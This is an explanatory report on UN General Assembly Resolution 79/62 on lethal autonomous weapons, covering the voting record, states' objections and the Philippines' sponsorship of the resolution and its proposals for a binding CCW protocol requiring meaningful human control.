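# The Philippines and UN General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons

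## What did Resolution 79/62 decide, and who opposed it?

On 2 December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62, its second resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Austria led work on the text, and the Philippines was one of the 16 states that submitted the draft. The Assembly's main decision was to hold two days of informal talks in New York in 2025, and most of the argument was about these talks. The resolution did not ban any weapons or open treaty negotiations.

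An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, classifies a weapon as autonomous if sensor processing, rather than human input, triggers the attack. By that test, a drone that flies to an area and strikes whatever matches a stored profile is autonomous, but a drone whose pilot picks each target from a screen is not. States have not agreed on a single definition, and some object to the word "lethal" in the UN's official name for the subject because it describes an effect rather than a kind of weapon.

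### Geneva and New York

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The talks began in 2014 and since 2017 have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. After the vote on Resolution 79/62, Human Rights Watch blamed the consensus rule for a decade of talks without a substantive outcome. In a 2023 debate, according to the United Nations verbatim record, Russia's delegate described the CCW as "successfully operating and adopting substantive reports" and pointed to 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that its members had adopted by consensus. The talks have produced principles and reports but no legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or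 protocol that obliges the states that join it.

Nearly every state in the world is a member of the General Assembly. Unlike the GGE, it passes resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block one. Its resolutions on a subject like this are not binding, but the Assembly can use them to make requests, encourage action and convene meetings. This was still worth having for the many states that had lost patience with the GGE. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, found frustration with the GGE in many of the statements that governments and civil society groups sent to the UN during 2024.

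Those statements resulted from the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, 78/241. Austria introduced it in 2023 with a cross-regional group of 43 co-sponsors, according to an overview by Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of more than 250 civil society organisations. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, Egypt's delegate argued that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The committee approved the draft by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

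Resolution 78/241 has four operative paragraphs, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). In them, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the problem, in particular through the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and report back, asked for the views of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well, and put the item on the next year's agenda. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came out in July 2024. It summarises what governments had written about definitions, dangers, possible benefits and next steps, without committing any of them to the summary. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also joined the International Committee of the Red Cross in appealing for a treaty by 2026.

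### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Austria told the First Committee that the 2024 draft took account of the report and responded to its recommendations, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* (2024). The official text of 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has sixteen preambular paragraphs, which set out background and concerns, and twelve numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the decisions.

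The first five operative paragraphs direct the issue back to the talks in Geneva. The Assembly noted the Secretary-General's report with appreciation (paragraph 1) and noted a broadly shared view that states should act "with utmost urgency", in particular through the GGE (paragraph 2). It encouraged all states to take part in the GGE, if only as observers, and to join the CCW (paragraph 3). It called on the GGE to fulfil, "as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025", the mandate that the CCW's members had agreed in 2023 (paragraph 4). The GGE answers to those members and not to the Assembly, so this was a request, softened further by the word "preferably". The Assembly also invited the CCW's members to take the Secretary-General's report into account (paragraph 5).

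In paragraph 6, the Assembly said that the subject needs a "comprehensive and inclusive" treatment that covers law, technology, ethics, humanitarian concerns and security. It then decided to convene "open informal consultations" in 2025 to consider the report, including matters that the GGE might not have discussed in detail (paragraph 7). It invited the GGE's chair to brief the meeting (paragraph 8). It scheduled two days of consultations in New York, open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross and civil society, including scientists and industry (paragraph 9). It asked the Secretary-General to facilitate the consultations (paragraph 10) and asked that they follow a GGE meeting if possible (paragraph 11). It also put autonomous weapons on the agenda of its next annual session (paragraph 12).

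The resolution mentions a treaty only in its preamble, where the Assembly noted "the repeated calls by the Secretary-General" to urgently conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument. This instrument would follow a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In UN drafting, "noting" a call means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The operative paragraphs do not act on the calls. They set no date for a treaty, create no negotiating body and give the New York meeting no power to adopt anything.

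Elsewhere the preamble goes a little further than the 2023 text. The Assembly added international criminal law to the bodies of law it says apply to autonomous weapons. It also added miscalculation and the worsening of existing conflicts and humanitarian crises to its list of dangers, which already included an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Finally, it reaffirmed the existing rule that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

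### How states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. On 2 December the Assembly adopted it by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it both times.

The UN General Assembly's roll call lists 15 abstainers: China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. They are not a bloc, and include Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, which agree with Russia on very little in security policy but, like Russia, did not support the resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted yes. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali had opposed the first resolution in 2023, the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported. A year later India abstained, Mali voted in favour, and North Korea went from abstaining to voting no.

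The votes on the whole text don't show what states disagreed about. UN procedure lets a state request a separate vote on a single paragraph, and after requests from Russia and Israel, delegates voted separately on 19 paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, recorded the tallies below in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Each tally lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

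| Paragraph | Subject | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 13 | Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | 138-1-20 |
| Operative 2 | Urgency, in particular through the GGE | 145-0-9 | 150-0-9 |
| Operative 6 | Comprehensive and inclusive approach | 148-0-8 | 152-0-9 |
| Operative 7 | Convening the consultations | 133-3-19 | 136-2-20 |
| Operative 9 | New York, two days, open to all | 131-4-20 | 134-3-21 |
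| Operative 12 | Agenda item for the next session | 144-2-9 | 150-2-8 |

Paragraph 9 had the least support of the 19. The fall from 166 votes for the whole resolution to 134 for this paragraph exaggerates the dissent, because 26 fewer states voted on the paragraph. Comparing it with other paragraphs gives a better measure. Nine states abstained on the comprehensive approach and none opposed it, while more than twice as many abstained on paragraph 9, which concerns a meeting in New York. Paragraphs 3, 4 and 5, which concern only the Geneva process and include the preferred deadline of 2025, were adopted without a separate vote.

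*General and complete disarmament* (United Nations, 2024), the First Committee's report to the Assembly, records how individual states voted in committee. Belarus, Israel, Poland and Russia voted against paragraph 9, on the New York meeting. Canada, Czechia, Italy, Singapore, Slovenia, South Africa and South Korea were among the 20 states that abstained on it, but all seven then voted for the resolution as a whole. The United States voted to keep the meeting but abstained on the preamble's mention of a treaty. Australia, Canada and South Korea also abstained on the treaty mention. States therefore had two separate reservations, one about where to hold talks and one about what the talks might lead to, and some states held only one of them.

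### Russia and India

Russia opposed the resolution. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) accuses the sponsors of trying to undermine the GGE by launching a "parallel discussion track" in New York under the pretext of inclusivity. Russia considers the CCW the only optimal forum because it brings together the states that are developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The delegate argued that a second venue would add nothing, since the GGE already admits states outside the CCW, and could make consensus harder to reach.

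Russia also objected to the resolution's substance. It holds that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation, and it opposes what it calls artificial prohibitions and deadlines. It complained that the text dwells on dangers, when in its view such weapons can outperform human operators and reduce errors. It also complained that the text switches between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could confuse the GGE's attempt to characterise these weapons. That last complaint is fair, because both terms appear in the text, sometimes within a few lines of each other. The complaint about dangers is weaker, because the preamble also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

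India abstained, on narrower grounds. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN called the CCW the appropriate forum and said parallel processes duplicate effort and resources. For that reason India abstained on paragraphs 7 and 9. It voted against the preambular paragraph on applicable law because it did not think human rights law and criminal law fell within the First Committee's remit, and against the one on risks to stability because it thought the paragraph included contentious concepts on which states had not agreed. But in the committee it voted to keep the reference to the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty.

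The sponsors had addressed the charge of duplication in the resolution itself. Paragraph 7 requires the consultations to proceed "in full complementarity with" the GGE and in a manner that supports its mandate. The chair's briefing and the request to meet after a GGE session serve the same purpose. A two-day informal meeting with no power to decide could hardly take the subject away from Geneva. But Russia was right that the sponsors wanted more than an exchange of views. Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament in the Austrian Foreign Ministry, told Klare that the GGE must move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible and that states also needed to "generate momentum" for regulation in other forums, including the General Assembly. Kmentt saw the New York consultations as a way to put pressure on the Geneva talks. Whether that undermines or helps the GGE depends on whether one thinks it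 would have produced results without pressure.

### The complaint from the other side

Campaigners thought the resolution asked for too little. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots called it a "modest approach" and a small step forward, and said it was "extremely disappointing" that states had not used it to launch treaty negotiations. The coalition had counted more than 120 states in favour of such negotiations in its October 2024 statement to the First Committee. It said the final text fell short of that support because a small number of "highly-militarised states", which it did not name, had demanded changes during the drafting. Kmentt, who was close to the drafting, lends the complaint some weight because he also regretted that the final text allowed only two days and lacked a more explicit focus on regulation.

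The sponsors won a very large majority for the text that remained. They could probably have passed a stronger one, since the Assembly does not require consensus. But a stronger text might have lost the support of some states that abstained on the treaty reference, including the United States, and a treaty would need to cover those states' weapons programmes.

### The New York consultations

Ninety-six states took part in the consultations at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* (2025), this was the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee opened it with recorded appeals for a treaty by 2026. Expert panels then covered subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights law,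 criminal law and ethics, and delegates responded with questions and statements. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that most of the states and civil society groups strongly supported a legally binding instrument. It also reports that the meeting gave delegations without a seat at the GGE a chance to learn and engage, which counts against Russia's claim that a second venue would add nothing. Both accounts come from organisations that want a treaty, and the meeting was not designed to produce an agreed text that could be used to check them.

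The agenda item in paragraph 12 allowed the Assembly's members to take up the issue again. On 6 November 2025, the First Committee adopted a third resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), states used the resolution to call on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

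## What part did the Philippines play in the resolution?

The Philippines was one of the original sponsors of Resolution 79/62 and voted for it in both the First Committee and the full Assembly. Philippine diplomats in New York had been asking for rules on lethal autonomous weapons since 2022, and the rules they sought went further than the resolution.

### Sponsoring the draft

Austria submitted the draft resolution, A/C.1/79/L.77, on 17 October 2024. The United Nations report on the committee's session records that it also acted for the Philippines and fourteen other states: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Mexico, New Zealand, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland, and Trinidad and Tobago. Twelve more sponsors, including Norway, Croatia and Ecuador, joined later, bringing the total to 28. The Philippines was the only sponsor from Southeast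 Asia.

The UN issued the draft on 18 October. The UN library's entry for it lists all 16 submitting states as "authors", a cataloguing label that does not show who wrote the text. A state that sponsors a draft from the start has usually had a chance to comment on the wording, but neither document attributes any wording to the Philippines.

Sponsoring a resolution is a stronger public commitment than voting for it, but it is also common. According to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Advocates Bridging Divides in International Security and Disarmament* (2023), the country co-sponsored 25 of the 61 proposals that the First Committee approved in 2023. The Philippine record on autonomous weapons stands out more for its consistency, as the country was one of only 13 that submitted the drafts of all three resolutions the Assembly adopted on the subject from 2023 to 2025.

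| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 78/241 | 79/62 | 80/57 |
| States submitting the draft | 27 | 16 | 21 |
| All sponsors | 43 | 28 | 31 |
| First Committee vote | 164-5-8 | 161-3-13 | 156-5-8 |
| General Assembly vote | 152-4-11 | 166-3-15 | 164-6-7 |

The number of sponsors fell sharply in 2024. Of the sponsors listed in the United Nations entry for the 2023 draft, 19 did not sponsor the 2024 text, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The 2023 resolution had asked for little more than a report, while the 2024 text set up a meeting in New York, which some governments disliked. Italy, Czechia and Slovenia, all sponsors in 2023, abstained in committee on the paragraph that scheduled the meeting. Fiji, also a 2023 sponsor, abstained on the whole resolution when the Assembly adopted it. The Philippines sponsored the more contentious 2024 text as well, which is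 better evidence of its commitment than its sponsorship in 2023.

The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs also wrote that 168 states had supported the 2023 resolution, but the UN General Assembly's *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) gives 164 votes in favour in the committee on 1 November and 152 in the Assembly on 22 December. The department published its figure on 15 November, before the Assembly had voted, so it must have meant the committee vote and overstated it by four. The lower total in December reflects absences more than lost support, since 26 members did not vote, including five of the resolution's sponsors. The United Nations roll call shows that the Philippines voted yes in the Assembly vote.

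### Votes on the 2024 text

In the First Committee, the Philippines voted yes in all 19 separate paragraph votes and on the whole draft. It also voted yes in the General Assembly on 2 December, according to the United Nations roll call.

As one would expect of a sponsor, the Philippines voted for parts of the resolution on which several of its close partners abstained, though those partners supported the resolution as a whole. It voted to keep the preamble's mention of a treaty, on which its ally the United States abstained, along with Australia and South Korea. It also voted for all five paragraphs about the New York consultations, on which South Korea and Canada abstained.

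The Philippines was among the 142 states that voted for the paragraph on applicable law, which only India opposed. Its delegation raised the point again in another committee the next day.

### From a general call to a treaty

Philippine officials raised the subject in New York a year before there was a resolution to sponsor. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called for legal rules to prevent the "weaponization of artificial intelligence" at the Assembly in September 2022. Ambassador Antonio Lagdameo reminded the First Committee of this call on 3 October and said that, "to this end", the Philippines and like-minded states had submitted Draft Protocol VI, a proposed new CCW protocol to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons (Philippine Mission to the UN, *General Debate of the First Committee*, 2022). Marcos's phrase was broader than autonomous weapons, because armed forces also use AI for work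 such as logistics and intelligence analysis. Philippine diplomats continued to cite his call when discussing autonomous weapons in later speeches.

Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo made a more definite request in September 2023, when he represented Marcos at the Assembly. He called on states to start negotiating legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, the Philippine newspaper BusinessMirror reported. Austria and its partners submitted their first draft resolution the following month. The Philippines sponsored it, although it did not ask for negotiations.

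In the Philippines' *General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), Ambassador Ariel Peñaranda repeated the call for legal rules and again pointed to Draft Protocol VI. The Department of Foreign Affairs later described the country as a "bridge builder" with a "middle-ground approach" at that session. This description fits the texts that the Philippines sponsored better than the country's own position, because a government that wants negotiations on a binding treaty is not in the middle of this debate. Such a government can still support a compromise that most other governments will accept.

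Manalo did not mention autonomous weapons in his speech the next year, *General Debate UNGA 79* (2024), which he gave three weeks before Austria submitted the draft of 79/62. He said that the governance of artificial intelligence, the internet and outer space must keep up with the technology, and that new rules should make human dignity the priority. He ended by listing fields, including disarmament, in which the Philippines offers "constructive solutions", and then asking for votes for a Security Council seat in 2027 and 2028. Sponsoring a popular disarmament resolution may have helped that campaign, but it is conjecture that the Philippines sponsored it for that reason, and the country had been supporting agreements of this kind for years.

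The Philippines made its clearest statement from the weeks around the vote on 6 November 2024, one day after the First Committee approved the draft. It spoke in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, during a debate on the protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war. In *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (Philippine Mission to the UN, 2024), the delegation called for firmer negotiations on a "robust and future-proof" binding treaty about autonomous weapons, within the framework of the CCW.

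That last condition bears on Russia's complaint that the sponsors were trying to move the subject out of Geneva. The Philippines, one of the sponsors, voted for every paragraph about the New York meeting and a day later named the CCW, which meets in Geneva, as the place for a treaty. It evidently saw the New York consultations as an addition to the CCW talks, not a replacement for them.

The delegation also listed the bodies of law it considers applicable: international humanitarian law, human rights law, international criminal law and the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act. The resolution lists the first three and the UN Charter but does not name state responsibility. Including it matters for accountability because state responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person, and it may be hard to convict anyone when a machine has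 selected the target. The delegation applied all these bodies of law to the development and transfer of autonomous weapons as well as to their use.

### The reasons given

On 23 October 2023, Christian Hope Reyes, a disarmament expert at the Philippine mission in Geneva, gave the fullest explanation of the country's policy. According to the Philippines' *Thematic Debate Cluster 4* (2023), the country's commitment to conventional disarmament rests on its "constitutional renunciation of war as an instrument of policy" and on international humanitarian law. Reyes said that a "humanitarian imperative" drives the policy, not merely strategic or security needs.

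The constitutional argument applies to conventional weapons in general and explains only part of the policy. Renouncing war as an instrument of policy does not determine which weapons a government may use to defend itself. Japan's constitution also renounces war, and Japan voted for Resolution 79/62 without sponsoring it.

The humanitarian argument is better supported. Reyes noted that the Philippines had ratified the Arms Trade Treaty and the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2022, which made it one of very few countries that had joined all the humanitarian disarmament conventions. Reyes also cited Southeast Asia's experience with cluster munitions, whose remnants endanger people for decades. The Philippine Mission to the UN added in 2024 that a 2009 law incorporates many obligations of humanitarian law into domestic law, and that the government has worked with the Red Cross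 to build them into military doctrine, field training and rules of engagement. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would extend a policy the country already follows for other weapons.

Reyes also gave a reason closer to self-interest. Emerging technologies, Reyes said, are an "equalizing factor" that helps countries develop economically, but their use in weapons creates humanitarian problems. The Philippines therefore wanted stronger legal frameworks, which would have more of a "moderating influence" on states able to build autonomous weapons. It also wanted people to retain meaningful human control, meaning judgment over the use of force and the ability to limit or stop it. Although Reyes did not say so, the argument implies that rules restraining better-equipped states bring security as well as humanitarian benefits to a country with limited means to compete in such technology.

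The Philippines weakens its case in these speeches by not explaining what existing law fails to cover. Russia and the Philippines both hold that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but Russia concludes that no new treaty is necessary, while the Philippines concludes that one is urgent. The Philippines mostly asserts that conclusion in its New York speeches, and it made its detailed proposals in Geneva.

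### The resolutions after 79/62

The Philippines supported the New York consultations of May 2025 both before and after they took place. Paolo Marco Mapula, a second secretary in the delegation, told the First Committee on 23 October 2025 that the country backed both the GGE and the informal discussions in New York. In the Philippines' *Thematic Debate on Cluster III* (2025), Mapula said that the process must lead to a set of elements for a "universally applicable, legally binding instrument". The instrument would have to respect humanitarian law, human judgment and human responsibility in decisions to use force.

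"Universally applicable" is an ambitious standard, since a treaty binds only the states that join it and many have not joined the CCW. Mapula did not repeat the 2024 condition that negotiations take place within the CCW, but this does not necessarily mean that the Philippines had changed its position on the forum. In the same speech, Mapula urged all states to join the CCW without delay, and a protocol to a convention with near-universal membership would be close to universally applicable.

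By then the Philippines had put its name to the third draft resolution, L.41, dated 14 October 2025. This draft is more favourable to the Geneva talks than its predecessor. It praises "substantial progress" in the GGE and calls the chair's rolling text, the working draft of elements for an instrument, a "significant milestone". It repeats the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but adds his remark that the work in the CCW is moving in the right direction. It asks the CCW's members to complete the elements for an instrument but sets no date.

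Mapula went further than this draft by saying that the instrument must be binding. The draft asks for elements of "an instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. It also refers to "the role of humans in the use of force" where the Philippines would say meaningful human control. It encourages states to hold "further exchanges" but does not schedule another meeting in New York, an omission that Stop Killer Robots regretted.

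The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations library. Abstentions had halved since the year before, and votes against had doubled. The draft, which the Philippines had sponsored, affirmed that international criminal law applies to autonomous weapons, as Resolution 79/62 had done. The Philippines had stressed this point, but the United Nations text of the final resolution omits it and names only the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law.

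Resolution 80/57 put the subject on the agenda again for 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to a fourth resolution, because the total in its headline matches none of the votes from 2023 to 2025. The total alone does not show whether the Philippines sponsored or voted for that resolution.

The Assembly has also opened a separate discussion of military AI, which covers more than weapons. It adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. The 2025 draft that the Philippines submitted on autonomous weapons takes note of Resolution 79/239 and asks states to ensure that the two discussions complement each other. The United Nations reported that in December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and decided to convene informal exchanges in Geneva.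 The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

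## What kind of treaty has the Philippines asked for in Geneva?

In the Geneva talks, the Philippines has asked for a new CCW protocol that would ban autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control and regulate the rest. It has pressed for one since 2022 without success. In November 2026, the CCW's members gave government experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

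### How the position developed

The Philippines was not an early advocate of a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, records that the Philippines joined the CCW talks in 2016, two years after they began. That April it supported further talks and suggested that they consider how to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, an idea that later became the core of its proposals. In 2020 it was still not among the 30 countries that Human Rights Watch counted as supporters of a ban. It had asked for binding rules only as a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 states that had called for a treaty several times since 2018.

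The Philippines became more active in 2021. On 3 August its delegate addressed the GGE on behalf of a group of eight delegations, mostly Latin American, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). The group had grown to ten members by September and eleven by December. It may already have been asking for a treaty, but the list doesn't include what the speakers said. The United Nations report of 2024 cites no written call for a treaty from the group earlier than a commentary dated 9 March 2022, when the group had 13 members.

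### Draft Protocol VI

In July 2022 the group presented a draft treaty to the GGE. It would be the sixth protocol to the CCW, whose existing five cover weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, the draft would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot control and those that do not comply with international humanitarian law. States would have to regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep meaningful control throughout a weapon's life cycle.

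Official accounts disagree about how many states proposed the draft. According to the press release of 25 July 2022, the Philippines acted with ten other countries, but the release names only nine. In a joint submission of May 2024, the group wrote that 13 delegations had proposed the draft in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic had since joined, making 16. In a December 2023 speech, *Opening remarks of Hon. Enrique A. Manalo*, Manalo counted "fourteen other countries", or 15 in all. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Pushes for Rights-Based Governance Regime on New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) repeats that figure and dates the proposal to 2023, which fits only the revised version. The joint submission is the best guide because the backers wrote it together and named the states that joined later. However, two of the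 16, Argentina and Uruguay, did not sign it, although the 2022 press release named both.

The revised draft has a preamble and eight articles. It would ban the weapons at every stage, from design and production to transfer and use. States would have to rigorously test weapons that remain legal, limit the complexity of their data processing and ensure that people can intervene and switch them off. Operators would need to be able to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an attack. Regular reviews would let states amend the protocol as the technology changed. For the 2023 revisions, the group took elements of its section on regulation from draft articles by the United States and its partners.

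The GGE was also considering voluntary measures in July 2022. Jonelle John Domingo, the Philippine delegate, said that a new protocol and voluntary measures were "not mutually exclusive". He suggested that states could put the principle of human control into a binding text and place voluntary measures in an annex. He argued that, after eight years of discussion, states had enough material to begin negotiating.

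In March 2023, Domingo explained how this would work in *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, a statement to the GGE from the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva. Delegations broadly agreed on the risks, such as hacking, acquisition by terrorists and automation bias (the tendency to trust machines' output too readily). They disagreed on whether each government should decide for itself how to reduce those risks. Under the Philippine proposal, a treaty would oblige every state to reduce them effectively, and each state would work out the details through its own practices. Domingo suggested that the good practices in the American-led proposal could supply those details.

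This was a sensible way to narrow the disagreement, but it could not remove it, because a government that rejects new legal duties objects to the obligation itself, however much freedom it has over the details. Domingo seems to have recognised this, because in the same statement he urged the GGE to seek an outcome "open to all options", including a non-binding one, so that every delegation could support it. He presented such an outcome as part of a three-step roadmap towards a treaty. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippine Statement for the High-Level Segment*, delivered at a conference in Costa Rica in 2023, says the Philippines would accept voluntary norms only to the extent that they brought binding rules closer.

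Domingo also described the proposed ban more broadly than the Philippines did later. He said it would cover weapons that are not predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and weapons that cannot operate within a responsible chain of command, including those that work through "machine learning and evolution". Taken literally, that would ban any weapon that recognises targets with software trained on data. He may have meant only weapons that keep changing their behaviour after deployment. The Philippines left machine learning out of its 2024 submission and based the ban on human control.

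### The 2024 submission

The Philippines' fullest account of the treaty it wants is its 16 May 2024 submission to the Secretary-General's report. The Philippines argued that states do not need an exact definition before they negotiate, because autonomy is a matter of degree and the technology changes quickly. As a starting point, it proposed to cover weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions", which are selecting, targeting, engaging and applying force to targets.

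This definition is broader than the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition because it does not require that the weapon can act without human intervention, so it could include a weapon that picks a target and then waits for an operator's approval. The breadth does little harm, since a weapon that fits the definition would be subject to the treaty's rules but not necessarily illegal.

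The Philippines proposed banning states from developing, possessing, transferring or using any autonomous weapon that meets either of two conditions. The first is that its autonomous functions are designed for use outside meaningful human control. The second is that its use cannot comply with humanitarian law or "the dictates of public conscience", a traditional phrase in the law of war for moral limits that apply in cases that treaties don't cover. The submission's examples include weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, or fighting soldiers from those who have surrendered or been wounded, and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

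The humanitarian-law ground mostly restates existing law, but the requirement of human control would add to it. In its submission to the same United Nations report, South Korea denied that compliance with humanitarian law necessarily requires human involvement. If South Korea is right, a weapon that could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians might be lawful today with nobody in control of it. The Philippines would ban that weapon. Its diplomats did not explain this gap in existing law in New York, and their main reason for closing it is moral. In its submission, the Philippines says that its position "transcends legal considerations" and rests on human dignity, which forbids reducing human targets to "mere data" for machines to interpret.

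In its submission, the Philippines did not propose a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although that principle could support one. A weapon that attacks people because their image or movements match a stored profile treats them as data, even if an operator can call it off.

For weapons that remain legal, the Philippines asked for regulations to ensure three things:

- People retain meaningful control throughout the life cycle of any weapon that incorporates autonomy.
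- Weapons do not rely on data that could perpetuate or amplify social biases, including racial and gender bias.
- States register, track and analyse autonomous weapons.

Both the ban and the regulations therefore concern human control. The ban covers weapons designed to operate without it, while the regulations would also apply to a commander who failed to control a controllable weapon.

The submission lists three elements of meaningful human control. People must be able to change the weapon's mission, stop it and restrict its ability to start an action by itself. They must be able to limit where, when and on what scale it operates and what it may target. They must also understand the weapon well enough to explain afterwards what it did, so that someone can be held responsible. The third element may be the hardest to satisfy, because even developers often cannot fully explain the behaviour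 of software trained on data.

None of the three elements requires a person to approve each strike. Suppose an operator sends a drone to a marked area for 30 minutes, restricts it to tanks and can recall it at any time. If the operator can also explain the drone's behaviour afterwards, it might meet the standard even though it chose which tank to hit. The Philippines also did not say how tight the limits should be. Pakistan's own proposal for a sixth protocol was more specific and would confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature and to areas without concentrations of civilians.

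### Interceptors and attack drones

In the submission, the Philippines accepted the military use of AI in navigation, combat management and precision guidance, for which it supports voluntary norms. It said that greater precision could help commanders comply with humanitarian law. Combat management is a harder case than navigation, because a system that ranks threats for a commander may in practice influence the choice of target, which is one of the critical functions. The Philippines did not say in the submission at what point such assistance becomes targeting.

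It also says that automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences are not lethal autonomous weapons systems, because they launch interceptors only at hostile aircraft and projectiles that are already approaching. The Philippines sees such defences as responding to armed conflict rather than starting it.

An attack drone might fly towards a naval base to find and strike a target of its own choosing. An automatic battery at the base might then detect the drone, classify it as hostile and launch an interceptor without waiting for a person. Both weapons select a target and apply force to it, so both fit the working characterization. Under the exception, however, the battery is a defence system because it engages something already approaching, while the drone is an autonomous weapon. Whether the drone is illegal depends on whether its makers designed it to operate outside meaningful human control.

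The case is less clear if the drone is circling several kilometres away and has not yet selected a target. It is arguably not "already approaching" the base, and the battery has to determine whether it is hostile. The exception assumes that this determination is correct, but a battery might mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat. The interceptor may itself be a drone that patrols and hunts other drones, with much the same hardware as the attacker. The Philippines wants a "clear technical distinction" between defensive systems and autonomous weapons, but here they differ mainly in how people use them. An invading army's air defences also respond to incoming fire, although that army started the war.

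According to the United Nations report, several states also wanted to exclude such defences because they are defensive, but added that these systems have operated for decades without legal controversy and that their algorithms are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same response. A battery that used probabilistic software to tell drones from birds might fail these states' test but still qualify for exclusion under the Philippine one, which depends only on the weapon's purpose.

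The exception's scope in a treaty is also unclear. The Philippines put it in a passage on export controls and asked states only to "consider" drawing the distinction. It exempted defences from the category of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but its proposed bans and regulations refer to "autonomous weapons systems", and its proposal on human control refers to any weapon that incorporates autonomy. On a strict reading, the battery might escape export controls on autonomous weapons but still have to remain under meaningful human control. The Philippines probably intended a full exemption, but a treaty would have to make that explicit.

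### The rolling text

From 2024 the GGE worked mainly on its Dutch chair's rolling text rather than Draft Protocol VI. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text did not have to become a treaty. The Philippines continued to ask for one. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs reported that Carlos Sorreta, the country's ambassador in Geneva, called existing frameworks inadequate in March 2025.

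In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW and three observers, but not the Philippines. Of the 15 other states behind Draft Protocol VI, all but Argentina and Nigeria joined the statement.

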